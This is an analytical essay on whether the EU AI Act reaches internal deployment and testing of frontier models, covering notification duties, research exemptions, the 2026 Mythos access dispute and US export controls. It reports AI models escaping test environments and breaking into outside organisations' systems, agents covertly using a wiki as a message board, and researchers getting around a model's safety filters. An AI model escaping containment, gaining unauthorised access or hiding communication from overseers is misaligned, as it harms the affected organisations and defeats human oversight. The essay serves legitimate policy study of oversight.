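*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 for six months before the public could. During such a period, a model can do damage if it breaks out of a test, an employee misuses it, or a thief copies it. Market-access rules can replace a duty to notify only if the European Commission hears of these dangers early enough to act, but the AI Act ties most of its duties to a model's entry into the European market.

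Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation without releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why it can be riskier than a public release. Employees often work with versions that comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. A company may also let an internal model read its private code, start training runs or direct other models, which it would never allow a customer's chatbot to do. A faulty public product leads to complaints, press reports and tests by independent researchers, but outsiders are unlikely to learn of an internal model's faults unless the company discloses them or something goes badly wrong.

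### What the Act leaves out

Article 2(6) of the Act exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that comes before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, says that the duties for general-purpose models apply once the models are on the market, but not when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

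These exclusions make sense for most products. A university group that trains a small model to study how models fail shouldn't need a compliance department, and a prototype toaster can do little harm outside the workshop. But a frontier model can do useful work for its developer, and cause harm far away, while it is still a prototype. Kwon and Casper trace the problem to the exclusions' origin in product law, which assumes that development ends before use begins and that the danger comes from customers' use.

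### Pistillo's case for covering internal use

Pistillo, of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, thinks the Act covers most internal deployment but calls the question open. The argument is easiest to make for finished AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it for its "own use in the Union", so a developer that gives an internal assistant to its staff in Dublin would be covered. The Act also applies to organisations in the EU that use a system, and to foreign companies if somebody uses the system's output in the EU. A Californian laboratory that runs an automated researcher on its own servers might therefore be covered if it sends the results to its engineers in Paris.

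Models are harder to bring within the Act's scope, because the article on scope mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. One of Pistillo's answers is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The definition refers to supply for use in the course of a commercial activity, and another EU regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial. The European Commission's guidelines also list a model used for "internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. Pistillo admits that this reading stretches the phrase's ordinary meaning and nearly erases the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

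Pistillo finds another argument for covering internal models more persuasive. Recital 97 says that a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A bare model can do little until software connects it to files, tools and servers, so almost every internal model that does useful work is part of a system. If these models didn't count, Pistillo points out, the Act could cover a company's weaker internal tools and leave out its most capable ones.

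This reasoning is good, but it relies heavily on a recital. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles but does not let them override an article. Recital 97 also contains the exclusion for purely internal processes, so a court that relied on the sentence supporting this argument would also have to apply the exclusion.

The dispute would then be about which processes are essential to a product. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, using a model internally counts as placing it on the market if the process is essential to something the company supplies to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. This clearly excludes a model that drafts the staff holiday rota, but a model that writes much of the code for training the company's next commercial model looks essential. Kwon and Casper note that Anthropic's chief executive reported in 2025 that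 AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. A company could still argue that its engineers would have managed without the model, only more slowly.

### How wide the research exemptions are

Pistillo reads the exemption for scientific research narrowly. The research must be the model's only purpose, and according to another recital, research aimed at products comes under the Act once the resulting model or system is in use. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation. There, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive people so that they can study deception, but not a model that a company uses to find better training methods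 for its next product.

Pistillo recognises the weaknesses of the analogy. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, so size is a poor way to tell pure research from product development. Purpose is not much better, since a general discovery about how models learn may be used in a product the following year.

Pistillo argues that the exemption in Article 2(8) covers only work done before any deployment, whether inside or outside the company, so it would end when employees began to use the model for real work. Even if a court agreed, this reading would not bring testing under the Act, because a company that is still testing a model has not yet deployed it anywhere. The accidents of summer 2026 happened during tests, so Pistillo's argument helps least with cases like these.

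Another difficulty is that the provisions Pistillo relies on repeatedly require something to happen "in the Union". Pistillo says it remains unclear how courts will interpret this condition. A developer that lets only its Californian staff use a model, and keeps the results in California, seems to stay outside the Act even on the broadest reading. Most developers could easily exclude their European offices from a sensitive project by changing which user accounts have access, so the condition makes the Act a poor basis for a warning system.

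### What regulators cannot see

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with California's and New York's, and with a US federal bill, as they stood in January 2026. In all four, they found that coverage of internal use is unclear, that checks are designed for products that don't change, and that regulators cannot find out for themselves what models a company has. The EU's text is vaguer on coverage than the two state laws, which expressly mention internal use and require confidential quarterly summaries of its risks. However, neither state law defines the "extensive" use that triggers some of its duties.

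The EU deals better with change, at least on paper. Internal models can change every week, because no customer depends on a stable version. The Code of Practice therefore requires signatories to update a Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it gets new tools or more computing power to work with. But the company decides what is material. Suppose a model passes 10% of a company's hacking tests when the company writes its report, and each week of further training adds two percentage points. After 20 weeks the model passes 50%, but the company could describe each weekly change as immaterial, and the Code's general six-monthly update would not yet be due.

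The lack of information is the most serious of these gaps for early warning. Kwon and Casper find that, for a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives the high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents. It does not receive the Model Report, with its test results, until release, so it would not see the growing abilities that might lead to an incident. The AI Office can demand documents, but this power helps only if it already knows what to ask for.

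The compute notice improves the EU's position somewhat, though Kwon and Casper give it little attention. Under the two-week rule, the AI Office learns that a large model exists, often before the company has finished training it. But companies have to give this notice only for some models.

### Three positions a model can be in

The information the Commission receives about a model depends on what the company plans to do with it. The table covers models above the Act's compute threshold from companies that have signed the Code.

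| Model | Before and during training | At release | After a serious accident in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never meant for the EU | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the harm reaches the EU and a court accepts that this brings the Act into play |
| Meant for the EU and still in testing | The compute notice, then the safety framework | The Model Report | An incident report, if the duty applies before release |
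| New internal version of a model already on sale in the EU | Probably no new notice, but an outline of planned changes in the existing Model Report | An updated Model Report | An incident report |

The European Commission says that providers must notify it about systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that trains a model only for its own researchers in California, or only for customers in Asia, therefore does not have to notify the Commission. If the company decides a year later to sell the model in Europe, it would presumably have to notify the Commission then, long after the training and perhaps after the most dangerous tests. Until then, whether it must notify depends on its intentions, which EU officials cannot check.

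Lawyers disagree most about a model that is meant for Europe but still in testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Commission repeated that the duties for an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Some of the Act's text supports this. Under Article 55, providers must assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The rule on early notices would also be strange if the Act had no force before release.

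The other side can point to the word "any" in Article 2(8) and to Recital 97's statement that the duties begin with market entry. It can also treat the early notice as a narrow exception, since a duty to report a model's size does not imply a duty to report its test results. The Commission asserts the longer period in its guidelines but does not argue for it. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) complains that the AI Office had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but that the Commission's guidelines contain no significant explanation. It also observes that the Commission's guidelines tie every example of market placement to the EU market.

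The Commission's authority is strongest over a new version of a model that is already on sale. The company is then clearly a provider, and if its duties last until the model is retired, they should cover further training of the same model. The Code also gives the AI Office some information about internal development. As Pistillo notes, the Model Report must cover versions the company uses as well as those it sells, and must describe any use of the model to develop or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. By reading the report carefully, the AI Office could learn of a stronger internal version before any customer did. It loses this early information when the company starts a successor with a new pre-training run, because the successor is a new model and its Model Report is due only at release.

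### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally when they broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

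None of the EU's formal mechanisms produced a warning before these events, and it is hard to see how they could have. The companies did not expect their models to get out, so even a full report on the planned tests might have contained nothing useful. It is fairer to ask how quickly and fully the Commission found out afterwards.

OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the Hugging Face breach, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). The Commission could do little with the information at first, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August, days after the news broke. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained of Europe's "silence", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

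In an earlier accident, in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but said the company had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv presents this in its headline as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledges in the article that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv also describes the incident as recently discovered, which suggests that OpenAI may not have known of it for some time. The Code's reporting deadlines would not have started until OpenAI knew.

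The Commission has tried to make reporting easier. It has published a template and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A company's lawyers may still hesitate, because a report gives the regulator a description of what went wrong.

After the summer, the AI Office examined documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over voluntarily, found them insufficient, and sent both companies requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October. Five days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, had told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The topics included whether companies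 run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The panel's experts worried that many incidents might be going unreported.

By early December the Commission was close to opening formal investigations. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg's sources said these could open that month or slip to January, and that the Commission had wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

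The Commission was therefore still gathering the facts more than four months after the Hugging Face breach. Whether a breach reached Europe is one of the first things an affected state would want to know, and under the 2001 articles on transboundary harm, the state of origin would have to pass on what it knew without delay. Staff numbers may partly explain the delay at the Commission. Soares reported in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

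Still, the AI Office had three things that a foreign ministry might not have had: a named contact at each company, a legal power to demand answers, and the threat of a fine for false answers. The companies' voluntary documents had not satisfied the Office, and it could insist on more.

### Whether the Act reaches a test that goes wrong

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, and said the Act's drafters never envisaged such escapes.

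An unnamed Commission official conceded to Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The official's position seems to conflict with the Commission's statement to Soares that the duties begin with pre-training. The two are compatible if the duties apply throughout but the Commission will enforce them only after an escape. However, a company that expects no enforcement during testing has less reason to take the duties seriously. The comparison with a virus also weakens the official's case, because laboratories that handle dangerous viruses must follow safety rules even while the virus is in the freezer.

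The Act's text gives the escape theory only modest support. The article on scope refers to placing models on the market, putting systems into service and using a system's output in the EU, but it does not mention effects on the EU market. The rule about output comes closest, but it covers systems rather than models, and it would be odd to say that the victim of a hack "uses" the hacker's output.

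Bloomberg's sources described a more promising theory, that the accidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would then accuse the companies of neglecting their duties as providers, without having to show that the escaped agent had itself entered the market. Article 55's reference to risks from development supports this theory. The theory is strongest if the tested model was a version of one already on sale in Europe. If the model was entirely new, the company would rely on Article 2(8), and the dispute would again be over whether that article's exemption for "any" testing covers all testing.

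The theories also have different implications for early warning. If the Commission's authority depends on an effect in Europe, it can act only after harm has occurred there, and it can never act on an escape that injures only Kenyans or Americans. If the duty to assess risk applies throughout development, the AI Office could ask about a company's containment measures before a test, as it has begun to do in some requests.

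Other experts are divided. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing, because the Act is product legislation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the powers it needs and should back the AI Office in using them. But the last power he listed, restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", leaves open what the Commission can do about models that have not been placed there. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin sees market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools, but points out that a company can reply that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another. He suggests holding companies to their commitments under the Code, and perhaps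 requiring them to limit a model's internet access until they have fixed the problem.

Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach but may not require companies to report similar accidents in the future. If they are right, whether the Commission learns of the next escape could depend on details that have little to do with how dangerous it is.

A notification treaty modelled on the 2001 articles would avoid much of this dispute. Those articles apply to a hazardous activity whether or not anyone sells the result, so a government could not use a model's prototype status as a reason to withhold notice. It would still have other excuses, including national security and the argument that software has no physical consequences. It would also first need a domestic rule requiring companies to report their tests, because it could not warn anyone about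 a test it did not know of.

### What new guidelines or a ruling would settle

The European Commission has said it will update its guidelines as technology and the market change. In an update, it could specify how serious an accident in testing must be before a company has to report it, and whether a model that helps build the next product is part of an essential process. It could also explain whether a company uses a model "in the Union" when only its Californian staff can log in. Companies that want good relations with the AI Office would probably follow such guidance, but a company that disagreed could ignore it and wait for a ruling from the Court of Justice.

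A court would have to decide whether Article 2(8) removes the duties on risk and incidents before release. If the judges agreed with Scannell, the EU would have to amend the Act to learn reliably of accidents in testing. If they agreed with the Commission, developers would have to report serious accidents at any stage with any systemic-risk model meant for sale in Europe. Even then, the full Model Report would arrive only around the day of release, and the Act would probably still not cover a model that its developer never meant to sell in Europe.

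Such a ruling could be years away, because the Commission would normally have to open an investigation, find a breach and impose a penalty, and the company would then have to challenge it. The Commission may instead accept binding commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic to contain their tests better and report escapes promptly. That might make both companies safer within months, but it would leave every other developer free to argue that the Act does not cover testing.

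## Does the leverage hold when a model is kept out of Europe?

A developer that dislikes the AI Act's conditions can decline to sell its model in Europe. The Commission then has little to threaten it with, since it cannot take away a market that the developer has already given up. Whether many developers would do this depends on how much their European customers are worth to them.

### What a company gives up by leaving

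In a simple version of the decision, a company sells in the EU if

P > K + L + I

P is the yearly profit from EU sales, K is the cost of compliance, L is the profit lost to delay, and I is the cost of disclosure, for instance if a leaked report helps a competitor. Training costs do not appear because the company pays them whether or not it sells in the EU.

Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from the EU. After paying to serve its European customers, it keeps half of that €4 billion as profit, so P is €2 billion. Suppose also that compliance costs €100 million a year and disclosure €200 million. The Act imposes no waiting period, but the extra testing and paperwork might delay European releases by a month, which would cost at most a month's European profit, or €167 million. The costs total €467 million, which is less than P, so the company stays. It would leave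 only if its European profit margin fell from 50% to about 8%.

The maximum fine for this company is €600 million, less than a third of its yearly profit from the EU, so even a maximum fine every year would not drive it out of the market. The fine alone might not make it comply, either. The company saves €467 million by ignoring the rules, and if it sees an even chance of the maximum fine, it expects to lose only €300 million. Adding a one-in-ten chance of losing the European market for a year would raise the expected loss by €200 million and make compliance cheaper.

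The fine depends on worldwide turnover, so it is most daunting for companies that sell little in Europe. At the same profit margin, one maximum fine would exceed a company's annual EU profit if less than 6% of its turnover came from the EU. A large Chinese developer with mostly domestic customers could easily be in that position, and might reasonably stay out of the EU market.

Most companies can keep selling older models in Europe while holding back their newest. The table compares, in millions of euros a year, the company's whole European business, a single new model that would add €200 million to its European profit, and a military project with no European customers. All the figures except the turnover, the EU share and the fine are invented.

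| | Whole EU business | One new model | Military project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from EU sales | 2,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Compliance | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Delay | 167 | 17 | 0 |
| Disclosure | 200 | 100 | 100 or more |
| Gain from selling in the EU and complying | 1,533 | 33 | None; a loss of at least 150 |

The company has a very strong reason to stay in Europe but only a weak reason to release its newest model there. If disclosure cost €140 million instead of €100 million, the company would be better off keeping the new model out. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) sees the Act as a possible "open-ended risk" for providers outside the EU, because providers cannot always control where people use a model's output. The firm thinks some may respond with strict terms of use and technical limits.

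### Military projects and downloadable models

The Commission has no leverage over the military project. The project earns nothing in Europe, so exclusion costs it nothing, and the Commission cannot fine a developer that never places a model on the EU market. Nor does the Commission have leverage over a civilian model that a government pays for and keeps within its own country.

Even if a military project had a connection with Europe, Article 2(3) would usually put it outside the Act. The article excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by armies or private contractors. It also excludes systems outside the EU whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, acknowledged the exclusion to a European Parliament committee on 6 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn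 that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

The exemption in Article 2(3) applies only to systems with an exclusively military purpose. Under the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian use remains subject to the Act, and a military system comes under it once somebody uses it for civilian purposes. The exemption also refers only to systems, so a developer that sells a general-purpose model to Europeans keeps its duties for that model when an army buys it too. But a model built only for an army falls outside the Act, both because of its purpose and because it never enters the market.

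The 2001 articles on transboundary harm also cover military work, as the example of the exploding weapons stockpile shows. A government could withhold most details under the national-security exception, but it would still owe its neighbours a general description of the risk. For military projects, a treaty could therefore produce a little information where market access produces none.

Downloadable models can reach Europe without their developer's help. Once a developer in China publishes a model's weights (the parameters that training produced), anyone can copy them. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model and ask European websites to take it down, but it could not recover the copies. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, finds that the law mostly covers this case already, but that downloadable files can still cross the border. It cites enforcement against the Chinese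 developer DeepSeek, in which the EU representative that the Act requires would have had no control over the copies.

If the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, a firm that builds the model into a European product becomes the provider instead. The EU can then hold that firm responsible, but the firm cannot report how the developer tested the model and may lack the staff to repeat the tests. People who download the model to commit crimes, such as attacking a hospital, will not report anything.

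An attacker outside Europe can use a model to break into European computers even if the model's developer blocks access in the EU. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, considers this case and finds it unclear whether the Act would apply. If it did, the Commission could pursue only developers with customers or property in Europe.

### Europe asks for access to Mythos

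The calculation above suggests that a company might stay in Europe while keeping its strongest model out. Anthropic did this in spring 2026, although the reason it gave was the danger of misuse rather than the AI Act.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, under which selected organisations could use a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair flaws in their software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it feared that criminals would use it for large attacks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. According to CMS, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, and was the only model to complete all 32.

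Anthropic's first partners for Claude Mythos were 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations that it did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The Commission's AI Office was in regular contact with the company under the Code of Practice, but nobody would tell Politico whether those conversations covered Mythos.

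On 17 April the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Code obliged Anthropic to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. Anthropic was discussing its models with the Commission, including the cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. Regnier also said that the Commission had "received certain information" from the company, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* reports. The Commission therefore knew something about the model, but it had no means of checking what Anthropic told it.

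Anthropic declined to attend the parliamentary hearing on 6 May, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Sioli told the hearing that talks between the AI Office and Anthropic had not led to access. The Commission began to refer openly to the powers it would gain in August, and Regnier said it would then "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos (LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). In May, OpenAI offered the Commission its new cybersecurity model.

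By 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times and still had no access to Mythos (Schaefer, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, 2026). Schaefer also reports that the American government opposed any wider distribution, citing security. At the end of May, Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to ask for the model again (Bloomberg, *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model*, 2026). A few days later Anthropic told the Commission that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could join Project Glasswing (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 1 June 2026).

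### The American order of 12 June

Anthropic released two more models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those filters removed, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

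The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's filters and used it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic said weaker models could find the same flaws. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models, so other researchers could test them.

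The Commission replied on Sunday 14 June. Regnier called the risk "a shared challenge" and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026). Neither statement included a threat of legal action, and the AI Act provided no basis for any, because it binds companies that want to sell in Europe and has no provision for a foreign government that forbids them to.

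ENISA lost its access too. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some of the roughly 200 organisations with the older Mythos Preview kept their access, including Cisco and the security company Dragos.

The American government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. To reach it, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government early access to its most capable models, prompt reports of serious misuse, and computing power for the government's own tests.

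The US government obtained more in less than three weeks than the EU had in two months of meetings, because it could order Anthropic, which is in its territory, to act. A notification duty would fall on the government that has this power, which is a considerable advantage over a rule that depends on a company's wish to sell abroad. But the same power let the United States cut off its allies without publicly explaining the danger.

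The order would have caused a sharper conflict if it had come after 2 August, when the AI Office gained the power to demand access to models. Nearly all of the Office's staff are foreign nationals under US law, so Anthropic could not have let them test Fable 5 without violating a similar order. It would presumably have obeyed the US government and contested the EU's fine afterwards.

On 10 September, five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released an improved version, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners on 1 September, so Mythos 5 was no longer the newest model.

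### Which models were on the EU market

The AI Office's powers over these models depend on whether Anthropic had placed them on the EU market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU. But the Act's definitions give a fairly clear answer for two of the three models.

| Model | Who could use it | On the EU market? |
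|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | Selected partners, mostly American | Probably not |
| Fable 5, from 9 June | The general public | Yes, from 9 June |
| Mythos 5, from 9 June | Glasswing partners; ENISA by September | Arguably, because it is the same model as Fable 5 |

The Commission itself described the cybersecurity models as unavailable in the EU in April. Laura Caroli, who helped to draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the market. The Commission could have argued that Anthropic supplied the model in the EU if a Glasswing partner's engineers used it in Dublin, or that Anthropic's internal use counted if the company relied on the model to build products for Europeans. CMS thinks Anthropic could probably have answered with the exemption for testing before release. That answer seems weak to the extent that partners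 were using the model to repair software people depended on, but the Commission would still have needed to show a link with Europe.

Fable 5 clearly entered the EU market. Anthropic announced that it was "available everywhere", and Europeans used it for three days before the American order. The shutdown did not undo that entry, because the definition depends on when a company first makes a model available.

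Mythos 5 is harder to classify. The Act's duties apply to a model, and Anthropic has said that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different filters. On that view, the company had to assess the risks of the unfiltered version from 9 June and cover that version in its Model Report, even though no European could buy it. Anthropic could reply that filters make a model safe enough to sell, and that the unfiltered version was a separate product which it had not offered in Europe. The first view fits the Act better, since someone who stole the model's parameters would not get the filters with them.

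If it is right, a developer that sells a filtered model in Europe also gives the AI Office a way to reach the dangerous version. But the Office could not use it in June, because it had no enforcement powers yet. If Anthropic took the extra time the Code allows, its full report on Fable 5 may not have been due until about the end of the month, when the model was already offline.

### What finally produced access

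The timing gives some support to those who credit the AI Act. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that complying with requests for information and access would become mandatory in August (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), and ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September. Anthropic had other products to sell in Europe and good reason to avoid a dispute with its new supervisor.

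However, Anthropic had offered ENISA access about two months before the powers began. By then OpenAI had made its own offer, which made Anthropic look uncooperative. The American government's attitude also mattered, as Anthropic was still working with the government at the end of June to extend Mythos 5 to international partners. The access ENISA finally received was voluntary, and it went to a cybersecurity agency that advises the Commission rather than to the AI Office, which enforces the Act.

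Britain's experience is the best evidence that market power was not essential to getting access. AISI tested Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, although Britain has a smaller market than the EU and no comparable law. The Decoder attributes this to £100 million of public funding, more than 100 technical staff and good relations with the companies. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Schaefer, called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with an institute with a proven record. Fines cannot create trust, and a company worried about leaks will prefer to show its model to testers it trusts.

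The dispute also exposed a weakness in the threat to close the market. European banks and governments wanted Mythos so that they could find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Members of the European Parliament were demanding access to the model, and nobody was proposing to ban it. The Commission was asking for access too, so it could hardly put pressure on Anthropic by threatening to exclude it from Europe.

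### Pressure from Washington

Even when a company wants to sell in Europe, its government can make the Commission reluctant to enforce the rules against it. The United States objected to the EU's digital rules much more forcefully in 2025. In February, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that burdened American technology companies. In April, the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice, according to press reports. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December, after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the country.

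In 2026 Washington applied more direct pressure, first opposing wider access to Mythos and then blocking it. The threat to limit chip exports may be the most serious for AI, because European developers and data centres depend on American-designed chips.

None of this visibly affected the frontier rules. The Commission published the Code despite the American letter, the duties and enforcement powers took effect on the planned dates, and the 2026 amendments changed neither. On 11 September 2026 Regnier told companies it was "high time" to get their house in order, and said the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. The requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic followed in October.

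American pressure may still have influenced decisions that outsiders cannot see, such as how quickly to open an investigation. By early December the Commission had not fined a developer or restricted a model under the Act. Its powers were only four months old and their legal reach was in dispute, so its caution does not prove it was intimidated. A better test will come if the AI Office finds a serious breach and the White House threatens tariffs on European cars in return. The Commission would then have to weigh the safety of one model against the interests of unrelated industries, and the company could escape the penalty without leaving Europe.

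### Why most leading companies have stayed

Supporters of the market-access route can reply that leading developers have so far complained about Europe without abandoning it. Most of the large American ones signed the Code, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back to Europeans as soon as the US government allowed it. Leaving would mean giving up many users. Under the EU's platform law, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, up from 41.3 million in the six months to March. The later figure equals more than a quarter of the EU's population, covers only that feature, and may have grown in the year since. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa was running at more than nine times its level of a year earlier, although this region is much wider than the EU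 and the company gave only the growth rate.

Meta is a partial exception. In 2024 it said it would not offer the EU its models that handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, denied people and companies based in the EU rights to the models, but let Europeans use products that others built on them. Meta kept its social networks and their advertising revenue in Europe throughout. It acted much like the company in the calculation, which gives up one model and protects a valuable European business.

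The number of European customers is a good reason to expect companies to stay in Europe once they start selling a model widely, but a much weaker one in the months before that. While Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, leaving Europe out cost it very little, because it was also turning away nearly all its other customers. A developer that fears its own model will often begin with a small release like this, so the Commission is likely to have the least commercial leverage when the model is newest and other governments know least about it.

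## Does what the Commission learns reach other affected states?

A notification duty is meant to inform the states at risk, so the AI Act can replace it only if the Commission passes on what it learns or those states can find out some other way. On 7 September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on an incident in which the company's AI agents had been using a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. According to Cornelißen, the Commission's spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, although The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew of the incident weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The public learned that the report existed but not what it contained.

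### What Article 78 forbids and permits

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects companies' intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code, as well as inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The Act expressly applies these rules to what providers of general-purpose models submit, so the rules cover Model Reports and incident reports.

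The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities as the reason for this secrecy. That reason does not refer to foreign governments.

Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for, so the data may be gone by the time a foreign government asks. The Commission must consult a national authority in the EU before disclosing information that the authority supplied in confidence. A French or German agency, for example, could therefore delay a warning, although it has no veto.

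Article 78 then makes two exceptions to confidentiality. Under paragraph 4, confidentiality does not affect the "rights or obligations" of the Commission and the member states to exchange information and issue warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. This preserves duties that exist elsewhere but creates none, and the Act's own duties of this kind apply between EU authorities. For example, a national authority that finds an AI system breaking the rules beyond the authority's own territory must inform the Commission and the other member states.

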